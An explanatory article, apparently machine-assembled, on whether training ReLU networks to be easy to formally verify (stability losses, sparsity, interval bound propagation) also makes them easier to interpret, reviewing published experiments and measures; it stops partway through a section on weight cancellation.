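# Does training neural networks to be easy to verify also make them easier to interpret?

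## What does it mean for a network to be easy to verify, and what does it mean for it to be easy to interpret?

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it meets a stated property for every input in some region, not just the inputs someone has tested. A computer program produces the proof, and nobody has to follow it step by step. Interpretability research instead tries to explain why a network behaves as it does, in a way that a person can understand.

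Since about 2018, researchers have been training networks to make it easier to prove things about them. Some methods keep neurons from switching on and off, some tighten the limits a program can compute for each neuron, some cap how strongly the output can react to the input, and some remove connections. All of these are called verification-friendly training, and all of them change the inside of the network. Those changes may also make the network easier for a person to understand, but whether they do depends first on what "easy" means for verification and for interpretation.

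### What a verifier proves

Most of this research concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to the total z. If z is positive, the ReLU is on and outputs z; if z is negative, the ReLU is off and outputs 0. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values, the last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

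A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of such a network. The property is usually robustness, meaning that small changes to an image cannot change its label. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard perturbation region, which contains every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of the original x by at most a fixed amount ε (epsilon). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with brightness running from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to a tenth of the full range. The network is robust at x if the correct label's score stays above every other score throughout the region. A verifier therefore looks for the smallest margin between the correct score and a wrong one, and checks whether it is positive.

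Other properties don't involve images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running set of test problems about 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

The simplest way to prove this kind of claim is interval arithmetic. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) gives an example small enough to do by hand, using the network y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) with both inputs in [−1, 1].

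- The sum x1 + x2 lies in [−2, 2].
- The ReLU cuts off everything below zero, so its output lies in [0, 2].
- Subtracting that from 2 leaves y in [0, 2].

So a three-line proof shows that y is never negative, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs. When a program carries the lower and upper limits through a whole network this way, layer by layer, researchers call the procedure interval bound propagation (IBP).

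The limits in this example are exact, because y is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 2 when their sum is zero or less. Interval arithmetic usually gives limits that are too wide. Suppose a network contains two neurons that both compute ReLU(x1 + x2), and the output is one minus the other. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently, so it gives [0, 2] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2]. Mao and colleagues note that such errors grow exponentially with depth.

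### Why exact answers are slow

An exact verifier has to deal with the kink in the ReLU. In the small network above, x1 + x2 can be positive or negative, so there are two cases. If the ReLU is on, y = 2 − x1 − x2, which has a minimum value of 0. If it is off, y = 2. Each case is linear, which makes it easy to solve. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that without ReLUs the task reduces to linear programming, a routine kind of optimisation.

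Verifying a network is hard when there are many cases to check. A ReLU is stable if it stays on, or stays off, for every input in the perturbation region, and a verifier can then replace it with a straight line. An unstable ReLU may have to be split into two cases, which doubles the total, so ten can give 1,024 combinations and a hundred about 10³⁰. The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need splitting, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need splitting.

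No verification method is likely to be fast on every network. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a standard assumption, some networks stay hard to verify even when random noise is added to every weight, so the hardness doesn't always depend on weights lining up exactly. This theorem is about worst cases and leaves open how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

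Some stronger statements have lost their support. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) derived explicit lower limits on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the conjecture in October 2026, so the limits now need another proof, though they may still be true. The refutation does not make verifiers faster. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), notes that the new algorithm does not carry over to hard problems in general, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

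### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves the property or finds an input that breaks it. An incomplete verifier computes limits once, as interval arithmetic does, and may fail to prove a property that is true. The best current tools combine the two approaches, starting with limits that are quick to compute and splitting the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose.

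The 2026 competition gives an idea of how much the splitting helps. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property from computed limits, without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Part of the gap between the two tools has other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has results on fewer sets of problems. Still, finding a failure seems to be much easier than proving that there is none. The networks in the competition ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, and most had fewer than four million, which is tiny next to a modern language model.

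A network can be robust without anyone being able to prove it. Adversarial training searches for the perturbed input that does the most damage, adjusts the weights to do better on it, and repeats. The search can miss a worse input, so the trained network is robust in tests but not proven robust. Certified training minimizes a computed upper bound on the worst-case error, or a close approximation of it, so that a verifier can later prove the network robust. Success is measured by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. A network's true robustness lies between the lower limit given by proofs and the upper limit given by attacks.

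Mao and colleagues measured how far apart accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, an adversarially trained network classified 98.97% of images correctly under strong attack, but the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first ten. A network trained with interval bounds classified 98.27% correctly under attack, and 98.26% were certified. The first network may be as robust as the second, but the verifier could not prove it.

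Networks can still take a long time to verify after certified training. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained with a recent form of certified training, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time, including 14% of the attempts on one network.

### What researchers measure when they measure interpretability

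Interpretability has no counterpart to a proof or a counterexample, so researchers use several partial measures. Most of those relevant here come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

The basic notion in interpretability is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a feature as usually corresponding to a direction in the space of neuron activations, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across neurons. The pattern is sometimes a single neuron, which is convenient, but often it involves several, and many neurons each respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early image model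 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, which is why superposition is worthwhile only when features are rare.

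A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large set, to try to undo this overlap. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to carry out a given behaviour.

Researchers currently disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for that early image model, and that ordinary flaws in the architecture had made its later layers look tangled. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons in a language model contribute to its output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Even if neurons are clean, there can still be too many to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in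 *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that the largest model in one family needs about twenty times as many neurons per token (a word or piece of a word) as the smallest.

Measures of interpretability fall roughly into five groups. One group assesses explanations of single decisions. For example, a saliency map marks the pixels that most affect an output, and researchers check whether those pixels trace the object or look like random noise. Another group measures how much features share neurons. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists three competing scores for this and adds a fourth, so there is no agreed measure. Researchers also count the neurons and connections in the circuit behind a behaviour, on the reasonable assumption that smaller circuits are easier to understand.

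Much recent work tests whether a unit (a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature) has one describable job. In a typical test, *DUNE* (2026) chooses the single concept that best explains a unit on one set of images, then measures how well that concept predicts the unit's activity on held-out images. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), one model used written descriptions of another language model's neurons to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, though, and most random text has nothing to do with any particular neuron. In both studies, a program rather than a person uses the description.

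The remaining measure, and the closest to what most people mean by understanding, is whether someone who has the explanation can predict what the network will do next. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask for this and more. They say a good explanation should be accurate and simple, make predictions that could turn out false, and hold up on data that wasn't used to form it. They cite two research groups that studied the same small algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Explanations that only look right are common enough that legibility should be defined as how readily a person can understand a network correctly, not just how readily they can form an explanation of it.

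### Should the two go together?

How easy a network is to verify and how easy it is to interpret both depend on how it is built, not only on the function it computes. One set of problems in the 2026 competition came from a tool called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but has more unstable ReLUs, which makes it harder to verify. A similar change can affect interpretation. Elhage and colleagues point out that in some layers one can scramble the coordinates and unscramble them in the next set of weights. The model still computes the same function, but its individual coordinates mean something entirely different. So training could in principle make a network easier to verify or easier to interpret without changing what it computes.

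The case for a link is that the same features make a network hard to verify and hard to interpret. If the inputs in the earlier example, y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), range only over [0.1, 1], their sum lies in [0.2, 2], so the ReLU is always on and the network is y = 2 − x1 − x2. A verifier then has no cases to split, and a person can state the rule in one sentence: raising either input lowers the output by the same amount. Each weight that training removes can also take a term out of the verifier's equations, and it leaves a person one fewer path to trace. Interactions between neurons loosen the bounds a verifier computes and prevent a person from studying one part at a time.

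However, the tight bounds a verifier needs don't explain what a neuron means. Knowing that a neuron's value lies between 0.2 and 2, for example, doesn't reveal what it responds to. α,β-CROWN produced its 1,982 proofs without anyone having to identify what any neuron represented. Stability is also local, meaning that it concerns only small changes around a given input. The neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts could stay on under small changes to any picture of either, which would make it easy to verify but no less confusing. Conversely, a neuron that detects only curves would be easy to describe but hard to verify if it hovered near its threshold.

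The two aims could conflict. A ReLU that is off for every input is stable, so training might achieve stability by shutting neurons down. If the network still had to represent the same features with fewer neurons, the theory of superposition would predict that the remaining neurons each represent more features, making them harder to interpret. But training might instead remove features along with the neurons, and the resulting network could be easier to interpret but less capable.

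Whether training a network to be easy to verify also makes it easier to interpret probably depends largely on the method. Removing a weight gives a person one fewer connection to trace, but tightening a bound may leave every connection in place.

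## What does training for stable ReLUs change inside a network?

People usually train a network first and try to verify it afterwards. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues argued for planning the two steps together, which they called co-design. They wanted networks that were robust and that an exact verifier could check quickly. Verification was faster when networks had few nonzero weights and many stable ReLUs.

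### A loss for stability

Write z(x) for the total that a ReLU receives on an image x. The condition for stability is then:

sign(z(x′)) = sign(z(x)) for every x′ within ε of x

A program checks whether a ReLU is stable by computing a lower limit l and an upper limit u for its input z. If both limits have the same sign, the ReLU is stable, and if l is negative and u is positive, the program has to treat it as unstable.

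The product of the two signs would be a perfect score, because it is 1 for a stable ReLU and −1 for an unstable one. But it jumps from one value to the other, and training works by following slopes. Xiao and colleagues therefore added a smooth substitute to the training loss for each ReLU:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Training reduces the loss, so lower scores are better.

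| Limits [l, u] | 1 + u·l | Score | State of the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | 3 | −0.995 | always on |
| [−2, −1] | 3 | −0.995 | always off |
| [−1, 1] | 0 | 0 | unstable |
| [−2, 2] | −3 | 0.995 | unstable |

The score is the same for a neuron that is always on and one that is always off, so the loss itself doesn't favour shutting neurons down, whereas interval-bound training tends to. The score is also only a rough guide to stability. A neuron with limits [−0.1, 0.1] is unstable but scores about −0.76, so training can lower the loss by shrinking a neuron's range around zero without making the neuron stable.

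The limits come from interval arithmetic, which can make a stable ReLU look unstable but never makes an unstable one look stable. Every unstable ReLU therefore adds to the loss, and so do some stable ones.

### Sparse weights did much of the work

Xiao and colleagues added their techniques one at a time to a small MNIST network, with ε = 0.1. They first added ℓ1 regularisation, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss and so pushes many of them to zero. They then used small-weight pruning, which sets every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero. The third technique, ReLU pruning, replaced a ReLU with a constant zero if it was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and with a linear function if it was off for fewer than 10%.

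| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable ReLUs per image | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22 s |
| Small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 12 s |
| ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| Stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

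The verifier's time limit was one hour per image for the first row, which covers only 100 images, and 120 seconds per image for the other rows.

Judging by its layer sizes, this network has about 4,800 ReLUs, so roughly two-thirds were already stable around a typical image after adversarial training alone, and about 98% were stable at the end. Penalising weights evidently stabilises neurons too. The ℓ1 penalty reduced the number of unstable ReLUs per image by about 1,000. The stability loss then reduced it by another 177, though far fewer were left by that point.

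Smaller weights make a neuron's ReLU input, z, move less when the pixels change, so fewer neurons can cross zero. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights 3, −2 and 0.5, and each pixel can change by up to 0.1. Lowering the first and third pixels and raising the second reduces z by as much as 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.55. The neuron is therefore stable if z starts at 0.6, but not if it starts at 0.5, because z could then fall below zero.

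Xiao and colleagues use the same calculation to argue that adversarial training encourages sparse weights by itself. An attacker can change the output of a purely linear model by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against that attacker has to keep the sum small, much as an ℓ1 penalty does. The argument is exact only for linear models. Xiao and colleagues did see many sparse layers in ReLU networks after adversarial training, but this was far from enough for the verifier (19% in the first row).

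The stability loss reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on its weight in training. With a heavier weight on MNIST, the network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as without the loss and the verifier was 65 times faster, but test accuracy fell by 1.00 percentage point.

Training for stable ReLUs reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 8/255, the stability loss cut the unstable ReLUs from 666 to 54 per image and raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%. But test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs. If so, some of the ReLUs that slow a verifier down also help the network classify images, and removing them makes the network simpler partly by making it less capable.

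### Later ways to stabilise neurons

The stability loss depends on computed limits, which get very loose in large networks. If a neuron's limits are [−20, 20], the loss is almost exactly 1 and almost flat, so its gradient is too small to guide training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid computing limits. They search for an image x′ near x on which the neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave on x, then train the network so that its neurons behave similarly on both.

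Ideally the loss would count how many neurons keep the same sign, but that count has no useful slope either. So Liu and colleagues treat each layer's totals as an arrow and use cosine similarity to compare the arrows for x and x′. The similarity is 1 when they point the same way. The loss gives more weight to layers with fewer neurons, because constraining the larger layers too tightly could limit what the network can learn. A separate term keeps the outputs for x and x′ close.

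They trained several networks on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and then verified them at smaller distances too. At ε = 0.2, the largest network, with about 1.9 million parameters, had 68.7% stable neurons with the new method and 4.3% with the older stability loss. The verifier proved 46.3% of images robust with the new method, compared with 1.5% for the older loss. Test accuracy was nearly the same, at 99.0% and 99.3%. Applying the older loss first and then adding the new one raised the proved share to 88.5%.

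Accuracy differed more on CIFAR-10, so Liu and colleagues also compared networks with matched accuracy. When both versions of a small network classified 75.0% of images correctly, the one trained with the new method had 46.3% stable neurons and was proved robust on 33.0% of images at ε = 2/255, compared with 8.5% and 1.5% for the older loss. At about 69% accuracy, the new method still produced more stable neurons (77.6% against 60.9%), but the shares of images proved robust were almost equal (46.0% and 44.5%).

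More stable neurons do not guarantee more proofs. At ε = 0.3, 52.5% of the large MNIST network's neurons were stable, yet the verifier could not prove any image robust within two minutes because the remaining neurons left too many cases to check.

The angle measure might also matter for interpretability. If features are directions in the space of neuron activations, then keeping the direction of a layer's vector steady should also keep its features steady when the image changes slightly. But weakly active neurons barely affect the measure. Two neurons with totals of 10 and 0.1 could change to 10 and −0.1, switching the second one off, and the cosine similarity would still be 0.9998.

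*VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024) instead edits a network after training. It works layer by layer to find the smallest weights that satisfy three conditions on a set of validation images. Each ReLU must keep its on or off state, each neuron's output must stay within a chosen tolerance of its old value, and the network must give the same label. Fixing the on-off states makes this a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The method fixes the states only on the validation images themselves, so it doesn't directly require ReLUs to be stable for nearby inputs.

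The edited networks were much easier to verify. On an MNIST network with two layers of 100 neurons, an incomplete verifier proved 70% of test images robust at a distance of 0.03, up from 3.5% before the edit. Baninajjar and colleagues also ran a complete verifier on a network with two layers of 50 neurons, checking 200 images against nine wrong labels each. Of these 1,800 checks, it proved 41 for the original network and 1,237 for the edited one. In 269 cases it found a counterexample for the original and a proof for the edited version, so the edit also made the network more robust.

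Removing weights doesn't always make a network easier to verify. Baninajjar and colleagues tested MNIST networks from another group, which had pruned between 10% and 90% of the weights, starting with the smallest. The pruned networks were no easier to verify than the unpruned original. Pruning small weights did help in experiments by Xiao and colleagues, but an ℓ1 penalty had already made many weights tiny.

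Editing a trained network this way could make it easier to interpret because there are fewer weights to explain. If the tolerance is zero, every neuron also gives exactly the same output as before on the validation images, so any description of its behaviour on them still holds. However, the MNIST experiments used only 200 validation images, and part of the sparsity may come from this small sample. A first-layer neuron has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, and a linear program with 200 conditions on a neuron never needs more than 200 nonzero weights to satisfy them. The pixels that keep nonzero weights may not be the ones a person would call important, since many neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information.

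### What a person gains when every ReLU is stable

An example from Xiao and colleagues shows how stable neurons simplify a network. The network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(−x + 2). Its output is their sum. Plain interval arithmetic puts the neurons in [2, 3] and [1, 2], and the output in [3, 5]. But both neurons are always on, so the ReLUs can be removed, and the output is (x + 2) + (−x + 2) = 4 for every allowed input. Xiao and colleagues use this simplification to tighten their bounds, but it is just as useful to a person, who can now ignore both neurons. A third neuron computing ReLU(x − 3) would always be off, so it could be deleted.

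The same thing works in a network of any size. With one hidden layer, the output is

W₂ · D · (W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are the constants, and D is a table with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. If every ReLU is stable, D is the same throughout the perturbation region. The network is then exactly linear there, with a single table of weights W₂DW₁ and a single set of constants W₂Db₁ + b₂. Always-off neurons drop out, and always-on neurons fold into the next layer. Further layers just add more tables to multiply.

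Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, use this fact in an interpretation method called OpenBox. They prove that a ReLU network is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, each covering the inputs that share one on-off pattern. For any image, OpenBox finds the classifier that applies and reports which input features most influence its decision. The explanation is exact, and images with the same pattern always get the same classifier.

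For an MNIST image, this gives 784 weights and a constant for each label. Drawing the weights as a picture shows how much each pixel raises or lowers the label's score. The weights are also the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each pixel and the basis of many saliency maps. A gradient normally describes the score only very close to an image. If every ReLU is stable, the gradient is the same across the whole perturbation region, so the gradient and the constant fully determine the score there.

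An ordinary ReLU network is already linear in some small region around almost every image, because a small enough change won't switch any neuron on or off. Training for stability can enlarge that region, but it rarely makes the network linear across the whole perturbation region. The most stable MNIST network in the table above still had an average of 101 unstable ReLUs per image. The other 4,700 or so can be replaced with linear functions, but about a hundred can still switch on or off, so a person can't read the resulting formula at a glance.

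In a perfectly linear region, the folded weights show exactly how much each pixel affects the output near one image. They don't show whether the network first detected a loop and then a stem before outputting the label 9, because folding multiplies all the intermediate steps together. Mechanistic researchers study those steps, so the folded weights leave out most of what they would want to know.

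### The pattern still changes from image to image

Stability is local, so a neuron can be on throughout the region around one picture of a 7, off throughout the region around another, and count as stable in both. A network could therefore have no unstable ReLUs around any test image and still use a different linear formula for each image.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, measured how often images share a formula. They trained networks to enlarge the linear region around each image so that gradients would stay reliable as explanations. Their method estimates how far an image is from flipping a neuron by dividing the size of z by how quickly z changes with the input. Training increases the size of z and reduces its rate of change.

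On MNIST, the typical distance from an image to the nearest flip grew about fifteenfold, from 0.0006 to 0.0092, with test accuracy unchanged at 98%. Yet the 10,000 test images fell into 9,986 different linear regions, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary network. When accuracy was allowed to drop to 97%, the typical distance rose to about 0.03 and the number of regions fell to 8,523. A person using the linear formulas as explanations would still need thousands of them. In the 97% network, some regions also contained different digits that look alike, such as a 1 and a 7.

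Those distances are small compared with the regions that verifiers work on. A change of total size 0.03 alters no pixel by more than 0.03, well within the usual ε = 0.1. So even in the 97% network, at least one neuron flips somewhere in the ε = 0.1 region around a typical image. Lee and colleagues did not use the stability loss, and a network trained with it might have larger linear regions. But they were aiming for such regions more directly than Xiao and colleagues were.

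Another experiment used a larger network and photographs from 256 categories. It searched for small changes to each photograph that would distort its gradient as much as possible. Training for linearity reduced the typical worst distortion by about 6% without reducing accuracy. The gradient changed far more easily than the label. Out of 1,024 photographs, these changes altered the predicted label for only 42 with the ordinary network and 40 with the more linear one. Proving that a label can't change therefore doesn't guarantee that a gradient-based explanation of it will stay the same.

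If every neuron had the same state for every possible image, the whole network would be one linear classifier. It would be easy to explain and verify, but extra layers would add nothing to what it could compute. In a useful network, at least some neurons have to switch state between images, and anyone who wants to understand the whole network has to explain those switches. The stability loss has little effect on them because it only discourages switches caused by small changes to an image.

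### Are the trained networks simpler?

Xiao and colleagues remark that many of their methods "appear to compress our networks into more compact, simpler forms". They suspect this barely reduces accuracy because most networks have more parameters than they need. The description fits ℓ1 regularisation and pruning, which remove parts of the network for every input. The stability loss, by contrast, makes the network simpler around each image, but the neurons it stabilises may differ from one image to the next, and Xiao and colleagues did not count how many could be deleted permanently.

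In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) counted the neurons that are stable for every possible image, with each pixel anywhere between 0 and 1, in networks trained with and without an ℓ1 penalty. They then removed or merged these neurons without changing any output. In MNIST networks trained without the penalty, they could remove almost nothing. With a penalty that did not reduce accuracy, they could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections. The networks do become simpler, but this comes from the ℓ1 penalty, and most of the neurons remain.

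The set of all possible images includes random noise, which a person trying to understand a digit classifier may not care about. When Serra and colleagues looked only at the training images, about 32% of neurons in their MNIST networks never changed state, and very few of those changed state on the test images. Someone interpreting the network could reasonably ignore these neurons even without a proof that they stay in one state for every possible image.

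They also found that some of the largest 1% of weights in the network could be deleted with no effect, because those weights belonged to neurons that never turn on. Judging connections by the size of their weights can therefore mislead an interpreter, and knowing which neurons are stable can help them avoid trying to explain connections that do nothing.

ReLU pruning is more worrying for interpretation. It sets a neuron's output to zero if the neuron is active for fewer than 10% of training images. Each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, so a neuron that responds only to 7s with a crossbar would probably be removed, even though a person could describe it in a few words. Test accuracy barely changed when Xiao and colleagues pruned these rarely active neurons, so they contributed little to accuracy. But such neurons are often the most specific ones, and removing them could leave a smaller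 network whose remaining neurons are harder to describe, though nobody has checked whether this happened.

None of the three studies that trained or edited networks for verification measured interpretability. Xiao, Liu, Baninajjar and their colleagues report accuracy, proofs and solving times, and the Xiao and Liu studies also report counts of stable neurons. None of the three tested whether neurons had clearer functions, whether circuits were smaller, or whether anyone could predict what the networks would do.

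Some verification researchers claim to improve interpretability, but they use the term differently. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, trained networks to judge whether a power grid is operating safely. They call a network interpretable once an operator knows which continuous ranges of inputs it will classify as safe or unsafe. That knowledge is useful and may well justify trusting the network in those ranges, but it doesn't explain how the network reaches its decisions.

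The closest we have to direct evidence is from Chu and colleagues, who used OpenBox to compare networks trained with and without constraints that kept weights sparse and non-negative. They report that the constrained networks based their decisions on more meaningful features, which made them much easier to interpret. But these constraints apply to the weights and do not require neurons to be stable, so the result is more evidence that sparsity helps interpretability than that stability does.

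## What does interval-bound training do to neurons and weights?

The stability loss uses interval arithmetic to check whether individual neurons can switch on or off. Interval-bound training carries the intervals through to the output and trains the network on the worst scores they allow. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) made this practical for large networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places interval-bound training at the core of all recent leading methods for certified training.

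### From a box of images to a loss

For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. Treat the perturbation region as a box. Each pixel has a centre, which is its own value, and a radius of ε.
2. Pass the box through a layer of weights. If the centres are μ and the radii are r, the new centres are Wμ + b and the new radii are |W|r, where |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed.
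3. Pass the box through the ReLUs by applying the ReLU to each lower and upper limit.
4. Repeat this up to the last layer. Then take the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label.
5. Compute the usual classification loss on these pessimistic scores, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

There may be no single image that produces all the pessimistic scores at once, so the loss in step 5 is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. Gowal and colleagues also keep part of the ordinary loss:

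L = κ · (loss on the image itself) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the pessimistic scores)

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls during training, often to 1/2, while ε rises slowly from 0. When Gowal and colleagues skipped the slow rise in ε, their MNIST networks for ε = 0.4 never got beyond 11.35% accuracy, about as good as guessing. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds with interval-bound training, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training.

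Interval arithmetic usually gives very loose bounds, but not on networks trained this way. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, intervals alone failed to certify 8.21% of test images, while a much slower exact solver failed on 8.05%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, where the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) proves that training can converge to a state in which the interval bounds closely reflect a network's true robustness, which is a theoretical reason to expect small gaps. The interval arithmetic is unchanged, so the improvement must come from the weights.

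### Why intervals penalise cancellation

The two-neuron network from the previous section adds z + 2 to −z + 2 for an input z in [0, 1]. Its output is always 4 because whatever z adds to one neuron it subtracts from the other, but interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent and gives [3, 5]. The stability loss would not tighten this interval, since both neurons are already stable.

Suppose this output is the score for the correct label, and the only other label always scores 3.5. The correct label's score is always 0.5 higher, but its pessimistic score is 3, so the computed margin is −0.5 and the loss is 0.97 instead of 0.47. If the slopes 1 and −1 are replaced with w and −w, the output is still exactly 4, but its interval becomes [4 − w, 4 + w]. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking w towards zero, even though this doesn't change the network's output.

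Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, turned this into a general theory, and a 2026 revision includes computer-checked proofs. They start with a network that has two layers of weights and no ReLUs. Each input can reach each output by several routes, one through each hidden neuron, and the strength of a route is the product of its two weights. The true radius of the output and the radius that intervals give are

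true radius = |W₂W₁| · ε

interval radius = |W₂| · |W₁| · ε

Propagation tightness is the true radius divided by the interval radius. The true radius is found by adding the strengths of an input's routes to an output and then taking the absolute value, so routes with opposite signs cancel, whereas the interval radius takes the absolute values before adding. If an input has two routes to an output, with strengths 3 and −2, its true effect is 1 but the intervals allow for 5, so the tightness is 0.2. The tightness is 0 in the two-neuron network. When it is 1, interval arithmetic is exact.

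For ReLU networks, Mao, Müller and colleagues measure tightness close to a given image, where the pattern of active and inactive neurons is fixed, so the network is linear. On a small MNIST network, this approximation had an error of at most 0.5% compared with exact calculations, for perturbations up to the ε used in training.

Intervals can become narrower without becoming tighter. Halving all the weights in a network without constants narrows every interval, but the true range shrinks by the same factor, so tightness stays the same. This helps reconcile two findings about adversarial training. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that searching harder for bad inputs during training lowers the interval loss, although the training never uses intervals. Mao, Müller and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly affects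 tightness.

They compared several methods on CIFAR-10. IBP-R adds an interval term to adversarial training as a weak penalty. SABR first searches for an adversarial input, then passes only a small box around that input through the network.

| Training | ε | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2% | not reported | 0.001 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 |
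| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 |
| Interval bounds | 2/255 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3% | not reported | 0.007 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 27.9% | 0.124 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 0.950 |
| Interval bounds | 8/255 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 |

The share of total route strength that works against the net effect is (1 − tightness)/2. In the adversarially trained networks, this share is almost exactly half, so the routes nearly cancel out. In the networks trained with interval bounds, it is about 10% at the smaller ε and about 1% at the larger one.

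### What low cancellation offers a person, and what it rules out

In the adversarially trained network, the routes from a pixel to a label nearly cancel, so tracing a single route would reveal almost nothing about the pixel's net effect. That effect is so small that overlooking a few routes could change its sign. In a network with tightness near 1, almost every route from a pixel to a label has the same sign as the total. A person could then study some of the routes and trust the direction they found, and could add up the contributions of different neurons without worrying that large positive and negative ones cancel.

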